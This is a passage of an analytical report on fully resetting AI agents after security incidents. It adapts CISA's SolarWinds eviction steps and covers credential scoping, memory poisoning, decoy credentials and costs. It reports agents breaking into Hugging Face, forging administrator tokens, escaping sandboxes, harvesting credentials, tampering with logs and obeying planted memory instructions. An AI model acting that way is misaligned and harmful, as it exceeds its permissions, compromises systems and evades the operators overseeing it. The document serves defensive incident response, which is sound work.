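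The initial 10% is invented, and no study gives a real figure. An operator can sometimes replace the guess with evidence by checking what the agent read. If the transcript contains a planted instruction, the chance that memory holds at least part of it depends on the memory system. Four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested stored at least part of the instruction in more than 95% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61% of runs in the basic test and 48% when memory already held earlier conversations. These experiments provide no estimate for other grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained connection to an outside server.

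In confirmed cases, the likelihood depends on what the agent did. If it broke into a system, it probably left something that could be used to get back in. Claude obtained credentials in all three incidents that Anthropic reported, and each credential was a possible way back in until its owner replaced it. Three incidents are too few for a percentage, and Anthropic found them by searching for successful break-ins, but intruders take credentials so often that the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the agent only sent an unauthorised message, there is much less reason to expect a foothold, based on AISI's findings.

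There is no figure for how many leftovers remain unknown after an investigation, even in confirmed cases. To measure this, researchers would have to record the complete state of a system before and after an agent's work, including accounts and credentials elsewhere, and compare the changes with what the operator's own search found. Muku's test with ten detached programs did this on a small scale for one kind of leftover. A similar test for copied tokens would be more useful to an operator choosing between a light reset and an eviction-grade one.

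## What would an eviction-grade reset consist of?

An eviction-grade reset begins with a list of everything the agent could have reached, whether or not a search has found anything wrong with it. The order of the later steps matters, because anything left over from before the reset could compromise the replacements.

Most of that order comes from CISA's eviction steps for networks hit by the SolarWinds compromise. A few of the steps need changing, mainly because an operator can stop its own agents, which CISA could not do with the Russian intelligence officers behind the compromise.

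### The order of work

| Step | In a SolarWinds eviction | On an agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Trace Orion's credentials to the systems they entered | Trace the agent's credentials to every system they could open |
| 2. Stop | No equivalent | Suspend every instance with the same access and copy the evidence |
| 3. Cut the network | Disconnect from the internet | Block traffic in both directions |
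| 4. Replace signing keys | Reset the master account twice | Rebuild the identity server, replace its key and reject the old one |
| 5. Cancel old secrets | Part of step 7 | Cancel every password, key and token in scope |
| 6. Rebuild | Rebuild machines the intruder altered | Rebuild machines the agent could have altered |
| 7. Issue new secrets | Replace all passwords, keys and other secrets | Give new secrets only to rebuilt machines |
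| 8. Restore | Restart machines and check that every step is complete | Return work that has passed review |
| 9. Reconnect | Senior leaders decide when they are confident enough | Bring back one kind of work at a time |
| 10. Watch | Monitor for days and weeks | Monitor, with decoy credentials in place |

Stopping "every instance" includes stopping instances of other models that share the same access, because a different model used the signing key that OpenAI's earlier agents had left behind. An operator may not have a quick way to stop them all. Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing a tool that can halt test runs across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

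A reset also needs to cover machines that are switched off. CISA told agencies to keep computers on as long as possible during an eviction so that each one received the changes. An agent platform may also hold saved machine images and paused sessions, which could bring back the old files if someone started them months later.

To cut the agent off from the network, the operator has to block incoming as well as outgoing traffic, because agents may have opened routes in from outside. The operator should do this with controls that the agent's credentials could not have changed. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created public entry points in the company's cloud that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A week earlier, agents had connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network.

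The operator has to change the signing key before cancelling tokens, because anyone with the old key can keep making new tokens. Changing the key also invalidates tokens that nobody has listed. On 9 July, for instance, agents obtained tokens valid for a year from OpenAI's package server. As with the double reset after SolarWinds, the operator has to make sure the old key no longer works alongside the new one. The operator can check this by signing a test token with the old key and confirming that every system refuses it.

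CISA put rebuilding before replacing secrets, since a hidden program could record the new passwords. But if the old secrets keep working during a long rebuild, any copies of them outside the network will work too. The operator can avoid this problem by cancelling the old secrets first and issuing new ones only to rebuilt machines, though the systems that depend on those secrets will be down until the new ones are issued. If the reset covers the store that holds the secrets, the operator should rebuild it before putting new secrets there.

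These steps deal only with leftovers, one of the three routes by which OpenAI's agents returned. Before reconnecting, the operator also has to fix known flaws and decide whether to run the same model again under the same instructions.

### Working out what the agent could have reached

The operator can find the scope with a short algorithm:

1. List every credential the agent held and every system it could use without logging in.
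2. Add every system that a listed credential opens.
3. Add every credential that the agent could have read on a listed system.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is added.

In symbols, let C₀ be the set of credentials the agent held, and let S(C) be the systems it could reach with a set of credentials C, including systems that need no login. Let R(S) be the credentials readable on those systems. Each round computes Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ R(S(Cₙ)), and the operator stops when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. The process always ends because the number of credentials is finite.

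Systems that need no login belong on the list because agents can find secrets there, as they did in the cache of OpenAI's package server.

Suppose a company has a coding agent with three credentials: a token for the code repository, a token for the bug tracker and a cloud login. The cloud login gives access to 40 stored secrets. A settings file in the repository contains one more password, and someone pasted another into a bug report. The first round therefore adds 42 credentials.

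| Round | Credentials to follow | New systems they open | New credentials readable there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 27 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 32 | |

The company has to replace 51 credentials, whereas a light reset would have revoked three. Most of the difference comes from the secrets store. If the cloud login had given access to only the one secret the agent needed, the first round would have added three credentials instead of 42.

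The company doesn't have to rebuild all 32 systems. Suppose the agent could read 20 of them but not alter them. The company can keep those 20 if it replaces any credentials stored there. The agent could have altered the other 12, but other companies run three of these, including the repository and the bug tracker. The company can't rebuild those three, so it checks their accounts, access keys, connected applications and settings. It rebuilds the remaining nine.

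The algorithm above is stricter than CISA's method after SolarWinds, which relied on evidence of where credentials had been used and which machines the intruder had altered. The algorithm is based on what the agent had permission to do, so it will include many systems the agent never touched.

Good logs could justify a shorter list, but only if the agent couldn't change them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, although none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors used. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies abroad recommend isolating agents where they can't write to logs and quarantining requests to delete logs, according to a personal blog, jcmunera.pages.dev.

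The list can also be too short, because the algorithm follows permissions and an agent may get further by exploiting a flaw, as OpenAI's agents did when they used an ordinary shared login to become administrators. If records show that an agent exceeded its permissions on a system, the operator should assume that it had full control there. CISA made a similar assumption about Orion servers when an agency couldn't explain how the servers' credentials had been used.

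An incomplete inventory causes the same problem. The team that helps customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, respond to security incidents reports seeing AI systems create service accounts, access keys and other credentials that never appear in responders' inventories, so teams can't tell how far a compromise could have spread (AWS, 2026). If an agent had five credentials and the operator starts the algorithm with only the three it knows about, the operator may stop with an incomplete list that looks complete.

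But if one of the 40 secrets in the example were the company's signing key, the next round would add every system that trusts that key, and the scope could grow from 32 systems to nearly the whole company.

### Watching first or cutting at once

Responders can act as soon as they notice an intrusion, or they can watch the intruder to learn what else is there. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned against acting too early in a joint advisory, AA20-245A. The text, available as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), lists several common mistakes:

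- **Resetting credentials pre-emptively.** The intruder probably has several, and can switch to another, create new ones or forge tickets.
- **Blocking the intruder's servers pre-emptively.** The intruder can cheaply set up new ones, and the defenders lose sight of what is happening.
- **Cleaning machines before copying the evidence.** This can destroy data that exists only in a machine's working memory.

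The agencies also warned that an intruder who realises they have been discovered may hide their tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware. They still wanted defenders to reset credentials, but in a planned operation that covered all compromised accounts and devices. If defenders don't want to alert the intruder, the agencies suggested reducing the privileges of the affected accounts.

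The advisory is six years old, and CISA (2020) has archived its announcement with material that may not reflect current policy. But the advisory's reasoning still helps show how agents differ.

A human intruder is beyond the defenders' reach and can respond to what they do, but an agent can't respond while it is suspended. The operator therefore doesn't need to worry about alerting the agent, as long as every instance stops. The operator also often has a transcript of the agent's past actions, so there is less to learn by watching it.

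Waiting is also more dangerous with agents because they can work quickly. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In 2014, OPM and US-CERT had up to 68 days between the first warning and the eviction to watch their intruder. OpenAI's agents were unusually persistent and ran with reduced safeguards, so most agents would probably do much less in 13 hours, but an operator who has just received an alert may not know whether it is dealing with an agent like these.

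After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the right test and let it continue.

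Because agents act quickly, an operator should act immediately rather than wait, but the warning against acting piecemeal still applies. If an operator revokes one token while 50 instances keep running, some of them may look for another way to finish their tasks. The operator should stop all the instances and cancel their access at the same time.

The operator also still needs to preserve evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the memory database and the model's weights. It also stresses keeping the model's raw outputs, because the model may not reproduce them even from the same input. If copying takes hours, the operator shouldn't leave the agent running meanwhile. A suspended process keeps its working memory, so the operator can suspend the agent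 first and copy afterwards.

AI Investigations (2026), an independent draft playbook, also recommends suspending an agent rather than killing it, but advises revoking its credentials first. This also disables programs the agent has started elsewhere, if they use those credentials, but the agent can react while it is still running. If the operator controls every instance, it makes more sense to suspend them first and revoke the credentials seconds later.

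Watching can still be worthwhile if an outsider is steering the agent through planted instructions, because suspending the agent doesn't stop the outsider and may warn them. The operator could instead limit what the agent can do while investigating the outsider's other access. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests switching an abused agent to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions. But read-only tools still let an agent read secrets, so they are suitable only if the agent can't reach anything sensitive.

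### Sorting wanted work from footholds

The victims of the SolarWinds compromise didn't want anything the SVR had made, so they could delete all of it, but an agent's operator deployed the agent and wants to keep its work. The coding agent in the example may have fixed 40 bugs, and one of those fixes may also create an administrator account.

Sometimes an agent's useful work is also its foothold, as with a nightly test job that keeps running after the agent has stopped. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points out that agent incidents often have no attacker. In those cases, responders can't sort the files by whether an attacker made them.

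The operator can more usefully ask whether an item can do anything, such as run, grant access or instruct an agent that reads it. Items that can't do anything are safe to keep. Of the rest, the operator sends to review any that a person could check in full, and discards the others.

| Item | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Reports and figures that only people read | Keep |
| Logs and transcripts | Keep as evidence, where agents can't read or change them |
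| Source code and settings | Review every change since the agent first had access |
| Documents that other agents read | Review for instructions |
| Scheduled jobs | Delete, then write new ones for those still needed |
| Compiled programs, installed packages and machine images | Discard, then build again from trusted or reviewed sources |
| Accounts and access keys the agent created | Discard |
| Context, summaries and stored memory | Discard, after making a sealed copy for investigators |

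For code and settings, the safest starting point is the last version from before the agent had access. The operator can then add the agent's changes back one at a time as each passes review. A recent backup may not be old enough. Anthropic's models broke into the first of their three victims in April, and Anthropic didn't find out until late July, so a June backup of the affected systems could have contained anything the models had left there.

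Reviewers will miss some things, particularly in large changes. If nobody can read all of a change, the operator should treat it like a compiled program and have the work redone. Another model could help review it, but a file may contain instructions aimed at that model too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests running them in isolated environments.

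Memory is the hardest item to sort, because an agent's notes mix useful facts with text that can influence it. In its playbook for memory poisoning, the Coalition for Secure AI instructs responders to suspend access to the suspect part of memory, analyse it, and delete or relabel the malicious entries. If the attack affected how the agent plans, they also reset or retrain it. Cleaning memory selectively preserves most of what the agent has learned, which is an advantage for an assistant that has worked with someone for a year.

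But selective deletion works only if responders find every bad entry. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often save new copies of a planted instruction, and Dash and colleagues described agents rewriting a planted instruction into a working procedure. An eviction-grade reset therefore discards the whole memory. If the agent had 400 notes, a person might need to restore only 15, such as the preferred date format and the command that runs the tests. The person should rewrite these from scratch, since pasting the old notes could bring back a planted instruction.

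### Checking that the reset worked

Some checks confirm only that the operator carried out the plan. CISA strongly recommended a process for verifying that each task was complete on every system. It also told agencies to check that any machine they had not fully dealt with was off the network. In the example, the company would check that all 51 old credentials fail and that all nine rebuilt systems came from trusted sources.

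The operator can also try to reproduce what went wrong, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. A single attempt is weak evidence because agents' behaviour varies. Even if an agent ignores a planted instruction in all 30 trials, it could still obey up to about 9.5% of the time, at 95% confidence. These trials also test only the problems the operator already knows about.

The operator can look for unknown footholds by planting decoy credentials, which look like real passwords or keys but open nothing. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm. The company could put a decoy in the settings file where the agent found the database password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an attempt would suggest that some program or agent is still collecting credentials. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, though it hasn't described them in detail.

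The cancelled credentials can serve a similar purpose. CISA told agencies to watch for failed logins after replacing the secrets for their network devices. A login attempt with one of the 51 old credentials a week after the reset means a copy has survived somewhere. Most such attempts will probably come from forgotten but harmless programs, so the company has to trace each one before drawing a conclusion.

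If nothing happens during the watch period, the operator can be more confident in the reset, but how much more depends on how likely a foothold was to reveal itself. Suppose a foothold survives with probability p, and would reveal itself during the watch with probability s. If nothing appears, the probability that one is still there falls to:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With p = 10% and s = 0.6, the result is about 4%. Out of 1,000 resets, 100 would leave a foothold. Of those, 60 would show signs of it and 40 would stay silent, as would the 900 clean systems. So the chance that a silent system has a foothold is 40 in 940. This assumes that clean systems raise no alarms, or that the operator correctly dismisses any they raise.

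With s = 0.2, the 10% falls only to about 8%. To get it down to 1%, the operator would need a watch that reveals 91% of surviving footholds.

A longer watch usually raises s, up to a limit. Cloudflare's alarm came 36 days after the October theft, so a 30-day watch would have ended before it. Some footholds, such as a planted instruction about a subject that nobody raises, may produce no visible sign in any practical period. If half of all surviving footholds were like this, the probability in the example could not fall below about 5%, however long the company watched.

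Nobody has published a value of s for agents. An operator could estimate its own by having one team hide harmless test footholds and counting how many the watch reveals. If it revealed six out of ten, the best estimate would be 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.88, which would put the remaining risk in the example between about 1% and 8%. Real footholds may also be harder to detect than the test ones.

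Some risk always remains, so the operator should document it before reconnecting, as CISA told agencies to do. The company in the example might record that it replaced 51 credentials and rebuilt nine systems, that it could only review the three outside services, and that the same model will return to work. The record should also include the estimates of p and s, their sources, and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

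The operator can then reconnect in stages. OpenAI has done this since July, deciding workload by workload which models to bring back, and didn't let even its lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically. If an alarm goes off after the first stage, the operator has fewer places to look.

### How this compares with current guidance

Much of the procedure already appears in published advice. The Coalition for Secure AI adapts the standard stages of incident response to AI systems. To contain an agent, responders disable its tools and tighten its permissions, and for a model with memory they reset the memory. Later they replace keys and tokens, rebuild from trusted baselines and restore service in phases. An eviction-grade reset would differ mainly in how much each step covers. An operator could follow the published advice and replace only the keys it knows the agent used.

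Advice from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man uses two different tests for which credentials to replace. For abuse of an agent or its tools, it recommends replacing the credentials "used by the agent's connectors". For a compromised plug-in or other outside component, it recommends replacing any that the component "could have accessed". An eviction-grade reset applies the second, broader test to agents. It's hard to see why an agent that has misused its tools should get the narrower test, since it may have read as many secrets as a plug-in.

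Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, a private playbook for Australian organisations, sorts agent incidents into six categories, each needing its own containment strategy. It warns that the "attacker" may be the organisation's own infrastructure, acting on corrupted instructions. That description only partly fits the OpenAI case, because the agents were the company's own but no outsider had corrupted their instructions.

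In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, notes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan is also a good place to keep the scoping list, because an operator who already knows that one login opens 40 secrets can start replacing them on the first day.

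The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) provides introductory guidance for security staff with no special knowledge of AI. Its sections on particular events cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its own task doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The Cloud Security Alliance sees a wider mismatch, because traditional response plans are designed for systems that behave predictably, have flaws that defenders can patch, and leave evidence in familiar places such as system logs.

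Governments have so far given more general advice. In a summary of its May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and control their privileges strictly. TinyFish quotes the guidance as telling organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This presumption is about how agents will behave, whereas the one in CISA's December 2020 order was about what an intruder had already left behind. The two complement each other, since a system designed for reversibility is much easier to rebuild. According to ASIS International, the agencies also recommend handling agent security within established cybersecurity frameworks, including those for incident response.

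Those frameworks are still changing. In slides from May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe the US government's instruction to NIST to help bring AI into incident response standards. Nelson (2026), lead author of the NIST standard 800-61, discussed possible changes to it in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. NIST also planned a workshop to identify gaps in existing guidance. In a separate project, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (2026), reported more than 500 responses to a request for views on agent security. The responses will inform a set of security controls for agents, which NIST was still preparing as of May 2026.

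## What would an eviction-grade reset cost?

In March 2021, CISA told the leaders of organisations with SolarWinds intruders in their networks that full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex", but it didn't give a price. The available figures are mostly plans and budget requests, and they combine the cost of removing the intruder with that of investigating the breach and improving security afterwards. For agents, it helps to separate these costs, because an operator would have to pay for an investigation and better security even after a light reset.

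### What the SolarWinds evictions cost

CISA told agencies to expect three to five days off the internet during eviction. They would then spend about 60 days tightening control of administrator accounts, for example by restricting who could operate machines remotely and making high-level privileges expire. CISA warned that this follow-up work had "high overhead" and would probably disrupt business, and said agencies must plan how to test for anything the changes broke.

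CISA published these estimates two months before the agencies' deadline. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that by August 2021 four agencies had completed the eviction steps or planned to, all with deviations from CISA's instructions. Another four had stopped after pre-eviction, as the rules allowed. GAO's account of the evictions doesn't include how long any agency was offline, and because of the deviations, the outages might not have matched CISA's estimate anyway.

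Less information is available about staff time. The group that coordinated the federal response met daily at first and lasted about four months. Of the 12 agencies that told GAO what they had learned from SolarWinds and a later attack on Microsoft e-mail servers, eight said that gaps in their network and log coverage had slowed their response. Five had needed new tools or changes to existing ones. Cloudflare is a rough comparison from the private sector. A large part of its technical staff spent almost six weeks on a cleanup that included replacing more than 5,000 credentials.

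The money is easier to trace, although the figures show what the government requested, not what it spent. President Biden's 2022 budget requested $750 million for nine agencies that the compromise significantly affected, an average of about $83 million each. Reuters' *Biden budget sets aside $750 million for SolarWinds response* (2021) described this as money for improvements to prevent another attack, in addition to a $500 million cybersecurity fund.

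One agency's request shows how little of this was for rebuilding. In the Treasury Department's *Cybersecurity Enhancement Account Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan*, the department asked for $132 million for 2022, of which $114 million was to address SolarWinds. The previous year's budget for the same account was $18 million. The new request included:

- $67.7 million for projects to hunt for intruders, collect logs and manage certificates;
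- $5.1 million to rebuild the compromised environment;
- $2.5 million for investigation and outside advice.

The rebuild was therefore less than 4% of the request, while the projects for hunting, logs and certificates were about half. The $5.1 million leaves out anything Treasury had already spent on the rebuild and the salaries of existing staff, so it isn't the full price. But the $83 million overstates the price of evicting an intruder from an agency, because it includes a lot of new security equipment.

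Security companies' surveys of the average cost of a breach are an even poorer guide. A breach can lead to lawsuits and lost customers however thorough the cleanup was, and companies that sell protection against breaches have an interest in a high figure.

### What OpenAI interrupted in July 2026

OpenAI's first cleanup caused little downtime, partly because it was narrow. The package server was out of service for little more than a day, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

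The second cleanup interrupted much more, as OpenAI describes in its technical report.

| What OpenAI did | What it has disclosed | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt a cluster, a database and storage systems | Work began after the alert of 19 July | When it finished, and how much computing time it lost |
| Switched off ExploitGym | It had blocked all new runs by 20 July | How much this delayed the testing of other models |
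| Blocked outbound network access | The block at first applied to every workload in the research sandboxes | How long it lasted, and how many projects it stopped |
| Stopped the research model and its derivatives | Training and use ended on 25 July | What the models had cost to train |
| Investigated | Teams from across the company took part, with outside lawyers and CrowdStrike | Fees and staff hours |

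The report contains no total in money, staff hours or computing time. If OpenAI replaced the 956 secrets that agents had read, that could have been one of the larger jobs.

Some of these costs would have been lower for other operators, and some higher. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the unreleased research model, and OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect the functions or availability of its products. A company whose customers rely on its agents every day could not stop them for a week without the customers noticing.

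Stopping the research model wasn't part of an eviction-grade reset either, because it dealt with learned behaviour rather than with what the agents had left behind. The investigation was also larger than most operators would need. OpenAI used AI tools to search the reasoning and actions in millions of recorded runs for the origins of the behaviour as well as for leftovers.

### The cost of resetting one agent

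No operator has published the cost of an eviction-grade reset of a single agent, so this section prices an example to show where the money goes. The company with the coding agent had to replace 51 credentials, rebuild nine systems and review three outside services. It also had to deal with 40 bug fixes and 400 notes. The times below are invented.

| Task | Time allowed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
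| Work out the scope and check the result | 5 hours in all | 5 |
| Replace 51 credentials | 20 minutes each | 17 |
| Rebuild nine systems | 2 hours each | 18 |
| Review three outside services | 1 hour each | 3 |
| Review 40 bug fixes | 15 minutes each | 10 |
| Read 400 notes and rewrite 15 | 3 hours in all | 3 |
| Repair five connections that the new credentials broke | 2 hours each | 10 |
| Total | | 66 |

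A light reset of the same agent might take two hours. The full reset takes 33 times as long and requires more than staff time.

**Downtime.** Eight people could do 66 hours of work in a day or so, but some would have to wait for others, because a machine must be rebuilt before anyone can give it new credentials. If the reset takes three days and the agent normally fixes four bugs a day, 12 fixes will be late. The company could run another agent in the meantime, but only on systems outside the reset.

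**Breakage.** Replacing a password breaks any program that still uses the old one. The company can warn the owners of programs it knows about, but credentials end up in places nobody recorded. Some failures also appear late. For example, a month-end report could fail three weeks after the reset, when the people who did it have moved on to other work. The table therefore allows for five repairs, but a company that has never changed some of its passwords could need many more.

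**Lost memory.** The company keeps the substance of 15 notes and discards 385. Most of the discarded notes were probably out of date or trivial, but a few would have saved time, such as one saying that a certain test always fails while the nightly backup is running. The agent, or the person supervising it, will have to work that out again.

A reset stops the agent's unfinished tasks, and someone has to redo the work the company discarded because nobody could review it. Another agent can do much of this, so the result may be mostly extra computing time and delay.

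**Other teams.** If one of the nine rebuilt systems is a test server that 200 developers use, they could lose up to 400 hours of work during a two-hour outage, six times as much time as the reset itself takes. The actual loss would be smaller, because most of them could do something else for two hours. OpenAI's July response also affected other teams, because it blocked outbound traffic for every workload in the research sandboxes, including those unrelated to ExploitGym.

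### Why frequency matters

The staff time needed for a reset can be reasonable after a break-in but impossible to sustain as a routine. If an operator has N agents, resets each one f times a year and spends h staff hours on each reset, it needs N × f × h staff hours a year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

Suppose a company resets 1,000 agents every week and spends two staff hours on each. That comes to 1,000 × 52 × 2 = 104,000 hours a year, or the work of 52 people. The table also shows what would happen if every reset took 66 hours.

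| How often the company resets each agent | Staff needed at 2 hours per reset | Staff needed at 66 hours per reset |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | 1,716 |
| Monthly | 12 | 396 |
| Yearly | 1 | 33 |

No company would employ 1,716 people to clean up after 1,000 agents. But if it reset the agents weekly, or 52,000 times a year in total, and only one in every 1,000 of those resets was a full one, the full resets would take 3,432 hours a year, less than the work of two people. Whether the company can afford full resets therefore depends mostly on how many it does, and which resets need to be full ones is a separate question.

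The formula counts each reset as a separate job, but resets overlap if agents share credentials or machines. If 50 agents use the same 51 credentials, the company only has to replace those credentials once to reset the whole group. This makes a full reset cheaper if all 50 agents need one, because it takes fewer staff hours per agent. If only one agent needs a full reset, sharing makes it much more expensive, because the other 49 have to stop too.

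The work each reset takes also depends on the time since the last one. An agent that has run for a week may have written ten notes and changed three files, whereas one that has run for a year may have changed thousands. Frequent resets leave less to review each time, but they prevent the agent from building up a useful memory. The operator can avoid part of this loss by having people write the important facts into instructions that the agent can read but not change.

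### Designing agents for cheaper resets

An operator can lower these costs by preparing in advance, and the most useful measures are short-lived credentials, a separate identity for each agent, disposable machines, fewer shared services and automated replacement of secrets. OpenAI, CISA and Treasury describe versions of several of these, but none measured how much the cost of a reset fell. The July incident shows where some of these measures stop working.

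#### Short-lived credentials

An agent gets a token that expires after, say, an hour, instead of a password that works until someone changes it. Any copy the agent leaves in a file also stops working, so nobody has to find it. If the 40 stored secrets in the example were tokens like this, the company could wait an hour and then replace 11 credentials by hand instead of 51, saving about 13 staff hours. CISA applied the same idea to people when it told agencies to make administrators' extra privileges expire.

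An agent can still do lasting damage before its token expires, for example by creating an account. It may also find a way to renew the token. In June, one of OpenAI's agents used the shared login to obtain a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the refresh token with a forged administrator token. The package server should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but it returned a valid token with administrator rights. Short token lifetimes also don't protect against a thief who has the signing key.

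#### One identity per agent

If each agent has its own account, the operator can shut out one agent without interrupting the others. The logs also show which agent did what, so investigators can start from a shorter and more reliable list of credentials. Separate accounts don't help where a system asks for no login at all. After OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared login to its package server, agents found on 8 July that they could query the server's token service without logging in. They obtained their year-long tokens the next day. Separate accounts also don't help when an agent reads passwords in someone else's files.

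Giving each of 1,000 agents its own account also adds administrative work. The Treasury Department noted that encryption keys similarly become harder to track as an organisation divides them among more systems and services. An operator that creates the agents' accounts by hand may end up with more forgotten credentials than before.

#### Disposable machines

The operator can start each task on a fresh virtual machine made from a trusted image and delete the machine when the task ends, so rebuilding becomes routine. In the example, if replacing each of the nine systems took ten minutes instead of two hours, the company would save 16.5 staff hours.

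OpenAI already gave every run its own container, a closed-off environment for running programs, but agents still left things for one another on the package server, which outlived the containers. On 9 July two agents also took control of the virtual machines in which their sandboxes ran. If the operator deletes only the sandbox after such a takeover, the virtual machine may still be compromised. OpenAI has since required every workload in that environment to run in its own small virtual machine, which should be harder to escape than a container.

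The image has to come from somewhere the agent can't alter, unlike the package server's cache, where one of OpenAI's agents swapped in its own software. Disposable machines are also of little use for databases and other systems meant to store information.

#### Fewer shared services

If an agent has its own storage and package cache, it can't use them to leave a password or an instruction for another agent. The operator can delete them along with the agent without disrupting a service anyone else needs. Separating them reduces disruption to other teams more directly than any of the other measures, because teams share fewer systems.

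But OpenAI set up its package server so that agents could install software more safely and reliably than by contacting public sites directly. An operator that removes such a server has to provide the software another way, perhaps by including it in each machine's image. Giving each of 1,000 agents its own cache also uses more storage and leaves more copies to update.

A compromise is to keep the service but give agents read-only access. The operator has to check that the access really is read-only, since an agent can still write to a server that fetches and stores whatever the agent requests. Separating services inside the company also doesn't cover public websites or other companies' storage.

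#### Automated replacement of secrets

Replacing the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read would take about 319 hours by hand, at 20 minutes each. Software can create a new secret, send it to every program that needs it, check that those programs work with it and cancel the old one. A good automated system might replace all 956 in an afternoon, with people handling only the failures.

Windows networks already do this for one kind of secret. Each computer has a password that identifies it to the network, and by default changes it every 30 days without anyone noticing. During an eviction, CISA told agencies to shorten the interval to two or three days and then restore the old setting. An administrator could therefore get thousands of passwords replaced sooner by changing one number.

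Regular replacement should also reduce breakage. If a program depends on a password that nobody has recorded, it will fail the first time the system replaces that password, probably on an ordinary day when someone has time to repair it. An operator that replaces everything for the first time during an emergency will find all of these programs at once.

This kind of system takes a long time to build. Treasury planned a central service to manage its encryption keys and quickly cancel any that were compromised. After a 12-month pilot, it asked for $740,197 to fund the 18 months of work needed to bring the service into initial operation. On that schedule, an organisation that started on the day of a break-in would not have the service in initial operation until two and a half years later.

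Automation can't replace a password written into a program's code, or one for an outside service that only accepts changes through its website. The system that issues the secrets is also an attractive target, so the operator has to secure it before relying on any secret it creates.

#### How much the measures could save

Suppose the company in the example makes 40 of its credentials short-lived, uses disposable machines and replaces secrets often enough that only one connection breaks instead of five. Replacing credentials then takes less than four hours instead of 17, rebuilding takes 1.5 hours instead of 18, and repairs take two hours instead of ten. The full reset takes about 28 staff hours, down from 66.

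More than half of the remaining time is spent reviewing bug fixes, notes and outside services. None of the five measures shortens this review much, because a person still has to judge whether each item is safe to keep. Smaller, clearly explained changes would help, and so would letting the agent alter fewer things.

If the preparation took 2,000 staff hours, it would take about 53 full resets to save that many hours. A company that expects one full reset a year could not justify the preparation on those savings alone and would need to count other benefits, such as cleaner routine resets and less damage when an agent goes wrong. A company that resets each of its 1,000 agents weekly could reach 53 full resets in about a year by making one in every 1,000 resets a full one.

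## Which agent resets need this standard?

An operator could assume at every reset that unknown persistence mechanisms remain, assume it only when specified evidence appears, or design its systems so that acting on the assumption takes almost no extra effort. Each approach has defenders in computer security, although most of them were writing about servers and networks rather than AI agents.

### Presuming it at every reset

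The main reason to do a full reset every time is that an operator who waits for evidence of a foothold will wait longest when the foothold is well hidden.

A branch of game theory supports this view. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) recounts that in 2012, after attackers broke into the security company RSA, its laboratory proposed a game called FlipIt. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password, and either can take it at any time with a move called a flip. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds that players can find out who holds the resource only by flipping. A player's score is the fraction of time they control the resource, minus a penalty for each flip they make.

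If neither player learns anything during the game, flipping at regular intervals from a random starting point is the best response to an opponent who does the same. The defender has no evidence to wait for, so they should clean up on a schedule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) applies this to reinstalling the software on machines, and *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) applies it to replacing keys. If an attacker takes over a server at a random point in a 30-day cycle, they keep it for 15 days on average. A 10-day cycle would cut that to five days but require three times as many cleanups.

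FlipIt assumes an opponent who keeps attacking, which fits an intelligence service better than a coding agent. It also assumes that each flip recovers the whole resource. A light reset that leaves a working token behind doesn't do that, so the game supports regular resets only if they are full.

Justin Smith of the software company Pivotal comes close to this position in VMware's *The Three R’s of Enterprise Security*. He wants organisations to replace credentials every few minutes or hours and rebuild every server every few hours, whether or not anyone has detected a problem. He argues that a serious attack needs time, credentials and badly maintained software, and that frequent replacement removes all three. Smith admits he is biased towards Pivotal's products and that the company was still working on automated credential management.

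### Presuming it only on evidence

In January 2021, CISA replaced its general order to rebuild with three categories based on forensic evidence. The argument for this approach is that full resets take staff time that operators could spend on the agents most likely to have left something behind.

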